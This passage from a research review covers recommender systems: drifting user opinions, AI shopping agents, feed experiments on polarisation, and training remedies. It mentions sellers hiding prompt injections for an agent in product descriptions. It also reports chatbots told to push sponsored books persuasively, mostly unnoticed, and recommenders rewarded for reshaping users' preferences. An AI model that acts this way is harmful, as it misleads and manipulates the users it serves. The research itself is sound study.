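| Always click | 8 | 0.38 | −0.22 | 0.94 |
| Cut down when drifting | 2 | −0.99 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Keep halving | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Clicking less when her opinion drifts is best for the user and reduces the platform's reward by more than three quarters. However, the penalty applies only to her opinion at the end of a block. With two clicks per block, her opinion swings from −0.99 to 0.32 and then returns over the next six posts. Few people's political opinions shift and return that quickly, and someone who cared about her own opinions would presumably mind the swing.

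The ranking of the policies also depends on how much she cares about drifting. If she cares mostly about enjoying the content, always clicking can be at least as good for her.

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) present a stochastic version in which the user has friends and clicks with some probability. Whenever her opinion is too far from where it started, she divides that probability by a fixed number, and she never raises it. They prove that if always clicking would pull her opinion too far, the probability falls to zero in the long run. Her opinion can still drift, because her friends keep clicking and their opinions influence hers.

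Neither paper works out the platform's best policy. The platform either repeats one recommendation or mostly repeats whatever has earned the most so far and occasionally tries something new. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave a platform that responds to shifts in opinion for future work. Their conclusion that the platform prefers passive users is true if its recommendations stay the same.

The equations of the first model suggest that a platform that knows her original opinion would do best to recommend posts close to it. If she always clicks, she ends up about 69% of the way from that opinion to the recommended position. Posts within about 0.14 of her original opinion would therefore never move her by more than 0.1, and she would never cut down. The platform would get nearly the full reward of 1 per post, instead of 0.21. Even with a passive user, this policy would earn more than recommending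 posts at the opposite extreme, which earns 0.94. So a platform in this model does best by showing people what they already believe, and has no reason to change anyone's mind. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, the platform did have a reason, because users clicked more after the system had polarised them. Her caution protects her from being pulled away from her views, but it also lowers a platform's reward for showing her a good argument against them.

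### Sending an AI agent instead

A user can also have software choose for her. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, describes three parties with different objectives when a personal assistant shops on someone's behalf. The user wants a light laptop with a long battery life, and has other preferences she hasn't stated. Her agent works from a list of conditions, such as a weight under 1.2 kg, at least 16 hours of battery life and one of three brands. The shop wants sales and revenue. The original game between user and recommender becomes two games, one between the user and her agent and one between the agent and the shop.

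The agent has an advantage the user lacks, because it can query several shops at once and combine her purchase history from all of them. Each shop has only its own part.

Sun limits the argument to transactions, since nobody can delegate the experience of watching a film. In *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify draw the line less sharply. They argue that delegation works best if people can state their preferences in advance, software can check the result and a mistake would do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none. For a decision in between, such as choosing health insurance, an agent might narrow down the plans and leave the final choice to the family.

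Both papers predict that some kinds of influence will weaken. A shop's page exploits human biases with pictures, prominent positions and time-limited offers, but the agent never sees the page if it exchanges structured data with the shop. Abdollahpouri and colleagues add that sponsored placements lose effectiveness when no human sees the list. Many of what Burr and colleagues call nudges would stop working, but what they call trading would continue, because a lower price or a longer battery life still counts in a product's favour.

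Sellers could try to deceive the agent instead of the user. They could inflate the specifications in a product's data, publish synthetic content designed to sway a language model, or hide instructions to the agent in a product description, a technique known as prompt injection. Sun also expects shops to infer more about the user from the agent's request. If the agent asks for a laptop under $1,000, a shop that would have charged $900 learns that it might get $990. A careful agent would withhold the limit and compare offers from other shops.

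An agent can also fail its user without manipulating her. If she tells it to buy a reliable laptop for work, it might choose the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore her unstated preferences about weight and appearance. Sun recommends that agents ask questions before they buy, but adds that many people don't know exactly what they want.

Neither paper tests these arguments with an experiment. The claim about nudges also has limits. Sun notes that some agents use the same web pages as people, where the position and wording of an offer could still affect the choice. The size of this effect has to be measured for each agent.

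Both papers mostly assume that the agent acts in the user's interest. If its maker earns a commission on sales, the woman buying the laptop is again relying on a recommender rewarded for something other than her interests.

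## How far real recommenders move people

A shopping assistant that earns a commission can cost its user money only if it can change what she buys. The simulations of polarised readers rested on a similar assumption, that people respond to what a feed shows them. Experiments on real people can test this, but they have to distinguish whether recommenders change what people choose now, whether they change what people want or believe later, and whether they do so because it brings in reward.

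| Study design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show people the same items in different orders | How much position changes immediate choices | Whether opinions change |
| Give randomly chosen users different feeds for weeks, and survey them | Changes in those users' opinions and behaviour | What would happen if everyone's feed changed |
| Change the ranking for a whole platform | The combined effect on readers, their friends and the people who post | What would have happened without the change |
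| Train two copies of a recommender, only one of which gets credit for later effects on users | Whether the system changes users because it pays | Whether other companies' systems do the same |

Only the company that owns a recommender can run the last comparison.

### Choices on the spot

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's page of popular posts. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and each person picked one to three to read more about. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers showed different people the same ten posts in different positions. They rotated the list instead of shuffling it, so each post mostly kept the same neighbours.

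A post's odds of being chosen were roughly 40% lower in the lower half of the list than at the top. When upvotes and comment counts were hidden, the odds in eighth place were 47% lower than at the top, with a 95% interval from 34% to 57%. In that condition, people picked the top post on about 36% of screens and the eighth on about 23%. Yet only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices, and position made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post.

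People were also more likely to pick posts that matched their interests. The odds were 40% higher for a post on a topic they had said they liked, and more than twice as high for one from a forum they had said they visited. Everyone had to pick a post from a static image, so the figures for a live feed may differ.

A recommender can also affect people's judgements, at least briefly. In laboratory experiments that Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published in 2013, people saw what was presented as a system's prediction of how much they would like a television show, and then rated the show. The researchers had altered some of the predictions, and people's ratings moved towards the false numbers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This is a problem for any system that learns from ratings, because the shift makes a wrong prediction look more accurate than it was. But the participants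 gave their ratings straight away, so the experiments do not show a lasting change in taste.

Chat assistants can add sales talk to their recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

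| How the sponsored books appeared | Share of people who chose one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top search results | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
| Promoted by a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |
| Promoted by a chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% |

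Position alone had little effect here, perhaps because shoppers with a search box can look for a book they already have in mind. Persuasion had a large effect, and the labels did not significantly weaken it. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot and 15% of those who talked to the subtle one reported any bias.

The stakes were low, though. Participants could swap their book for $1, and more than 60% in every group did. So the chatbots were mostly moving people between books they valued at less than a dollar, and it may be much harder to talk someone into buying the wrong laptop. People persuaded by a chatbot kept their book about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. When participants then learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and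 by 1.2 points in the search group.

Because the researchers told the models what to promote, the experiment shows how much an assistant can influence what people buy, but not whether an assistant rewarded for sales would learn to do this.

### Political opinions

To find out whether a feed changes opinions, researchers have to alter it for days or months. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and other academics altered feeds with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election, and published the first results in 2023. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on these either, and neither did showing fewer posts from like-minded sources.

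Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar results when they built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on people's opinions about policy, although the exposure was brief.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that changing how many hostile political posts people saw affected their affective polarisation. This is the tendency to like one's own party's supporters and dislike the other's, and surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model picked out political posts that combined several signs of hostility,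 such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two changes had opposite effects of similar size, which is reassuring. About three quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while reading, but this did not show up in the survey afterwards.

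Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that X's own ranking can move opinions too. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). For example, it raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from about 20% to 25%. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

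The researchers suggest that the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users who were new to it began following them. Someone who later switches the ranking off still sees posts from the accounts she follows. Meta's experiment tested only switching the ranking off, so this could explain its null result. But people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may differ from other users in ways nobody measured. X has also changed its ranking system since the study.

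### Five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five replacements for the platforms' rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 participants used a browser extension that altered their feeds or, in the control group, left the feeds unchanged. The researchers' polarisation index combined participants' feelings about each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. The table gives the change in this index in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

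| What the ranking did | Change in polarisation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up posts with qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Replaced political posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
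| Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

The combined effect is very small. On the thermometer, the gap between feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but the interval runs from a narrowing of 3.0 to a widening of 0.1. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of growth. They had also planned ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. All five estimates are in the same direction, though. It seems that changing a feed can slightly reduce hostility between parties, but the data are too noisy to show which ranking does it best.

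The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They made people's reported experiences of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.062), a statistically stronger result than the one for polarisation. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, one of which was also among the two that most clearly reduced polarisation.

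Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (0.11 to 0.62) and time on Reddit by 0.20 (0.05 to 0.34), but time on X rose by 0.32 (0.17 to 0.47). These changes are small in minutes because the extension worked only in a desktop browser. Participants averaged about three minutes a day on X there, so the increase was roughly a tenth.

### Why the results differ

Longer experiments did not always have larger effects. Three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect on Meta's users, but a week with most hostile posts removed did affect X's users. The share of a person's reading that an experiment changed may matter more. Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, and the extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts that one group would have seen. In the six-month experiment, the rankings affected about nine minutes of browsing a day across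 three sites, and people's phones still showed the usual feeds.

A chronological feed also removes many other posts along with some hostile ones, and it may add different hostile posts, so its effects could partly cancel out.

Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's ranking on feelings towards the parties. They found a political effect only because they also asked about inflation, immigration, Trump and Ukraine, on which people may change their minds more easily. Their null result on polarisation is compatible with the small effect of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found, because its interval, judging by the p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.03.

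The platform may matter too. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X at the start, the effect on polarisation shrank to −0.015 (−0.046 to 0.016). Perhaps X's feed has more hostility to remove, which would fit the null results on Facebook. But the interval includes the original estimate, so the difference could be due to chance.

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept posting as before, while journalists and politicians kept writing for the old ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would have a larger effect, because less polarised people share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their design.

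Very large samples do not solve the problem. Twitter kept a random group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. Using this group as a baseline, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. But the people in the group still read posts by users who were competing for attention in a ranked feed. The study also measured only what the ranking showed, so it can't establish whether readers' beliefs changed.

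Changes to a whole platform have the opposite weakness, because they leave no comparable group on the old ranking. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimated what Facebook's feeds would have contained without three changes to its ranking, one of which explicitly reduced the visibility of political news. The estimated effect on the volume of political posts was less than 1%, which is surprisingly little. This estimate depends on how well a statistical model can predict what four years of feeds would have contained without the changes.

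*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the whole network with a chronological feed for every user. The change lowered engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. If even the direction of the effect can vary by month, it is risky to multiply the result of an experiment on individuals by the number of users.

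### Feeds that never find out

A feed may be narrow simply because the recommender has never learned what else the user likes. People often attribute narrow feeds to steering instead, meaning that the system keeps a user on a few topics because that makes her more profitable.

Suppose a system has shown a user 100 celebrity clips, of which she watched 5, while she watches 20% of everything else. Her tastes have since changed, and she would now watch 30% of celebrity clips. If the system averages all its records, its estimate will reach 20% after 150 more clips, because she will then have watched about 50 out of 250. This would take 15 days at ten clips a day, but the system shows her only one a day because its estimate is low, so it takes five months.

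Luo, Yao and Zhang argue in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) that something similar happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform tried to discourage late-night use by raising the ranking scores of short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random tenth of users, and ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in her feed.

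The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that those users liked it. The campaign forced it to explore, and when users responded, it updated its estimate of their tastes and the new feed kept them watching. Several results support this. Categories that tended to appear in the feeds of celebrity fans, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of recommendations and kept it after the campaign. Livestreams, which this recommender doesn't rank, gained no viewers.

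The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Advertising would be expected to make people keener on celebrity-related videos in particular, but they became slightly more likely to watch almost anything the system recommended. This is consistent with improved matching within categories, though Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out advertising.

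However, the details only partly fit this explanation. If the system had learned that users liked celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained the most. Its share of recommendations was only 0.58% higher over the next eight weeks, up from 2.03% to about 2.04% of the feed, whereas the share of games rose by 3.89%. People who stay up later may simply watch more games and anime, so the late nights may have caused the new mix rather than the reverse. The theory also predicts the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. It is also surprising that the system could learn so much from one clip of under thirty seconds, unless its earlier estimates were based on very little evidence.

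The experiment does show that a tiny change to a feed can affect people's behaviour for weeks. It also suggests a way to test whether a system leaves out a category because it lacks data on the user's interest or because it is steering her towards narrower tastes. The test is to show her the category at random and see whether the system keeps recommending it after she watches. A system that lacked data should start recommending the category, while one that earns more reward from a user with narrower tastes should drop it again. The lasting change in the Chinese feeds fits a lack of data better.

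The system apparently learned more about what its users would watch, and they stayed up later. This explanation is not necessarily less comforting than one in which the system knew little about its users. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether users who stayed up later were glad they had.

### Whether it pays to change people

The experiments give some indirect evidence about whether platforms gain from changing people. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that removing the hostile posts made no significant difference to time on the site, likes or reposts. Stray and colleagues found that people spent more time on X under four of the five rankings they tested. If X's ranking had been polarising people because this kept them there longer, they should have spent less time there with a less polarising feed. On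 Facebook, people did spend less time under four of the five rankings, so the evidence there is more consistent with an incentive to polarise.

However, participants in these experiments saw different posts, so a rise in engagement may mean only that the posts were more interesting. To measure how much a change in the person affects engagement, an experiment would have to give two groups different feeds for some months and then put both on the same fixed feed. Suppose the first group then clicked on 32% of posts and the second on 30%. Since the groups would differ only in their earlier feeds, the extra two clicks per hundred posts would come from how those feeds had changed people.

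Even that would show only that an incentive was present, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, not that the recommender had learned to act on it. To test whether it had, the company would need to retrain the recommender without credit for those extra clicks and see whether it still showed people the same things.

No outside study has shown which later clicks a deployed recommender's training credited to a change in someone's opinions, or what the system would have recommended if those opinions could not change. X's published weights show which actions count towards a post's score, but not whether the ranker has learned to make people more likely to take them. Luo and colleagues came closer than most, using random assignment and detailed platform logs. But the platform would not tell them the size of the boost, and they had to use what the recommender showed people next to infer what it had learned.

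## Changing what the system is rewarded for

If a recommender could earn more reward by changing its users, the company running it can guard against this without first proving that it happens. The company can keep the extra reward from influencing training, define the reward to exclude it, penalise changes in users, or reward something other than engagement. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly in simulations and small studies. The European Commission has said that TikTok should change how it chooses videos for its feed.

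### Hiding the incentive

Making a recommender myopic, so that it optimizes only immediate reward, hides the incentive to pursue later reward. Clickbait is still rewarded because it gets clicks immediately, and an outer training loop such as population-based training can reveal the hidden incentive to the system.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to deal with outer loops. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward now to get more later, another learner receives the extra reward because the first has already moved to a different copy.

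In the earlier A/B test on the annoyed reader, the ranker that provoked her won by 17.5 clicks to 12 over 30 recommendations. Suppose the company instead tests the rankers on two such readers and swaps the readers after every recommendation. The provoking ranker then loses clicks by annoying both readers, while its rival shares the clicks gained afterward. The provoking ranker gets 17.0 clicks and its rival, which provokes nobody, gets 17.8, so the company keeps the rival.

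In Krueger and colleagues' two unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with an outer loop that acted after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news site, the test most like a real recommender.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the news-site experiment and found a likely reason. Swapping slowed learning at first, so readers' interests changed more slowly. But practice on many groups of readers eventually made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows readers the same topics more often, so their interests ended up changing more. Farquhar and colleagues add that learners return to the same copy after a full rotation, so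 swapping only weakens the incentive.

A company could try something similar by moving users between versions of its recommender during an A/B test, but this would make long-term harm harder to notice. Pinterest followed the same users long enough to discover that one of its penalties was driving away less active users. If it had kept moving users between versions, those losses would have been spread across every version.

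### Leaving out reward gained through the user

Farquhar and colleagues would change the reward to remove the incentive to manipulate users. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its feed should produce. Their path-specific objective counts the reward that an action brings directly and ignores any reward that comes from changing the delicate part. In a causal influence diagram, this means cutting the path from the recommendation to the reward that runs through the user's later preferences.

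The calculation is counterfactual, and for a feed it has four steps:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as a random recommendation.
2. Predict the preferences $Z_{\bar a}$ that the user would have later if the system took the default action.
3. For each recommendation $a$ that the system might make, calculate the total reward as if she had those preferences, whatever $a$ would really do to her.
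4. Make the recommendation with the highest total.

In symbols, the system maximises the expected value of $U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$ instead of $U_a$.

In the example of the annoyed reader, suppose the system makes three recommendations and its default is a familiar article. Showing her an opposing article first actually brings 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.3 clicks, compared with 1.2 for three familiar articles. The path-specific calculation instead values the later articles at 0.4 each, because that is how often she would click if she had not been annoyed, so provoking her is worth only 0.9. Provoking her is still worth less over a longer horizon: 11.7 over 30 recommendations, compared with 12 for showing only familiar articles.

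A system trained this way can still respond to changes it has no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in to collect the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A recommender could likewise respond to a user's new interest in gardening without being rewarded for creating it.

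Farquhar and colleagues then trained recommenders on the simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. They tried three ways of filling in the counterfactual interests: simulating readers under random recommendations, assuming a simple rule for how interests grow, and using the interests that readers had at the start. All three slowed the change in interests by similar amounts, though simulating random recommendations worked slightly better. Accuracy was about the same as when interests were not treated as delicate, and training took less than 15% longer.

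The main weakness is that side effects remain. A reader who often clicked on opposing articles would still get them, and they would still annoy her. In the simulation, even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically, but they note that the content someone finds most interesting may happen to be what would radicalise her.

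The result also depends on what the designers classify as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues did not count readers' loyalty to the site as delicate, on the grounds that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The methods therefore had no appreciable effect on how the mix of readers changed. A recommender could still gain by attracting predictable readers and losing the others, which is one of the shifts that worried Krueger and colleagues.

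A platform would also have trouble with the second step of the calculation. No experiment can show a user one article while giving her the preferences she would have developed after another. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify these effects without further assumptions. They could calculate the effects in their simulation, but a company would have to rely on a model of its users that it could check only indirectly.

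### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2022) accept that a recommender will change people, and they try to limit the change. In their method, a company estimates how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it, then compares those changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the company has reason to trust.

Carroll and colleagues made the estimate from past records by training a neural network to predict a user's next choice from what she had seen and chosen before. The network outputs her estimated preferences, and a fixed formula turns these into a predicted choice. Running the network forward with a new recommender supplying the items simulates each user's future. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, which the method needs because nobody can observe preferences directly.

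To measure how far a change departs from a safe one, Carroll and colleagues represent items and preferences as lists of numbers. An item $x_t$ is worth $x_t^{\top}u_t$ to someone with preferences $u_t$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The distance for a policy $\pi$ is

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

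Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item she chooses under the policy, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what she has come to want, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what she would want if her preferences had changed only in the safe way. The distance is large if she values her feed much more than she would with those safe preferences.

Suppose a user reads ten political articles. Each is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.3 to her safe self, so the distance is 5. If she has also lost a love of cooking but the feed never offers her a recipe, that loss adds nothing to the distance. The formula therefore measures whether her safe self would have liked the content, which is only part of how much she has changed.

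Carroll and colleagues treat two sets of preferences as safe, the ones users start with and the ones they would develop with a random feed. Their penalised system maximises the sum of three values: what the content is worth to users as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with the random feed. The simulated users are the ones described earlier.

| Value of the content, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
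|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, the long-horizon system's engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28 and its combined score rises from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the penalised system was trained to maximise the combined score, the rise shows that training worked, but not that the score measures what is good for people. The paper calls the new engagement "slightly lower", but it is 30% lower, a fall that would alarm most companies.

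The last column also shows that this distance, unlike an ordinary one, can be negative. Measured from users' initial preferences, it is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because the content suited users' original tastes better than their current ones. A system that serves people's old tastes this well may be holding them back.

A real platform would have to calculate these scores from its own model of users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, they overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-horizon system, trained on simulated users, at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Their estimate for the penalised system was close, at 15.15 compared with 15.52, and the two systems were still ranked correctly. But a company using these estimates to decide whether a system was safe enough might have wrongly approved the unpenalised one.

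### What is a natural preference?

Carroll and colleagues call the preferences that develop with a random feed "natural". Their ideal is how someone's preferences would change if she could take in all the available content and fully control how it affected her. Nobody can do that, so they approximate it with random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's influence over what she sees.

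A random feed still influences the user, though. If two thirds of a platform's videos are about celebrities, random selection will show her mostly celebrities, and creators may have made those videos to do well under an earlier ranking system. The natural path may also be bad. Someone who is becoming more isolated might benefit from a feed that introduced her to a local choir, but the penalty would discourage this because it changes her interests. Carroll and colleagues recognise that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

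Using her initial preferences instead avoids the random feed, but it treats every change as a possible problem, and people's tastes change for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The first is often better, because a good argument should be able to change someone's mind.

### Earlier and later selves

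Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask more generally which preferences a system should satisfy if it can change them. An ordinary decision process has one reward function, which assigns a number to each action and its result. Their "dynamic reward" version has a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$ the person might be in. An action can change both the outside world and $\theta$, so the designer has to decide which state's reward function to use to evaluate each action.

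The conspiracy theory example gives these totals over three steps, with each exposure worth −100 to the man's original self and 100 to his converted one:

| Preferences that count | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The ones he has at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| The ones he has at the start | 30 | −300 |
| The ones he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

A recommender that adds up clicks over a long horizon uses the first row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. The last row is worse because it rewards anything that leaves the user approving of what the system did to her, so the system can gain by changing her even when it optimizes over a single step.

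His starting preferences look safe in this example only because he started out sceptical. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when he began using the system, it would keep him one and try to reverse any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Judging by a person's starting preferences can also lead a system to make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that judges everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he wants to stop. It will also have changed his preferences, which is what judging by the starting ones was supposed to discourage.

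Carroll and colleagues examine five other choices, each with its own cost:

| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| The ones he would have had without the system | The system cannot help him to improve on them, and may still change him in pursuit of them |
| His current ones, provided that the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system can do nothing |
| His current ones, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
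| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Those of every self he could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often the system can do nothing |

The final option, their own proposal, allows a system to change someone only if all of that person's possible selves would accept the result. This would permit a tutor whose pupils were better off by everyone's standards, but in the conspiracy example and several others it permits only inaction.

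Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either make the system so cautious that it does very little or make a moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. That seems right, but it doesn't prove that every feed will do serious harm, because the examples are tiny and chosen to show that each rule can fail somewhere. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

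Part of the difficulty is that the formalism has no direct way to represent a person's preferences about how she changes. The would-be poet might say that he wants encouragement for a year and then an honest conversation. A user might want a feed that teaches her to enjoy long documentaries. If people can express such wishes, a company has less need to guess whether to follow their earlier or later preferences.

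### Asking users what they want

A company can replace part of the engagement reward with a reward based on what users say. It can survey them, but very few users answer surveys, as Kuaishou found. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people also rarely use controls such as "see less often" buttons, and that these controls often don't work when people do use them.

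CTRL-Rec lets a user write a request in ordinary language, such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". It adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r)=\sum_k w_k f_k(u,i)+w_{\text{control}}\,v(u,i,r).$$

The first part is the platform's existing score for user $u$ and item $i$, based on signals such as the probability of a like. The new term $v$ estimates how well the item fits the user's request $r$, and $w_{\text{control}}$ sets how much $v$ counts.

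Having a language model judge every item against every request would be far too slow for a catalogue of billions, so the developers had one make 220,000 such judgements in advance and trained a smaller system to imitate them. That system turns each request and each item into a list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to get $v$. It can prepare the items' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one further calculation by a language model. The request can therefore affect which items the platform retrieves as well as their order, which matters because reordering can't help someone who wants history programmes if the platform hasn't retrieved any.

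The developers tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with CTRL-Rec and ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone.

| Measure | With CTRL-Rec | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
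| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films they had already seen | 5% | 15% |

All the differences except the one in films marked "interested" were statistically significant. The paper says that the method did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Film enthusiasts choosing something to watch are also unusually willing to describe what they want, while someone who opens a video app on the bus may not want to write anything. The study also doesn't show whether people would keep using the feature after the first evening.

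In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose broad values instead of topics. The 19 values come from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, achievement, tradition and tolerance. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly a post expresses each value from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The post's score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight. A post rated 6 for caring and 0 for the other values scores 6 for someone who gives caring a weight of 1, and −6 for someone who gives it −1.

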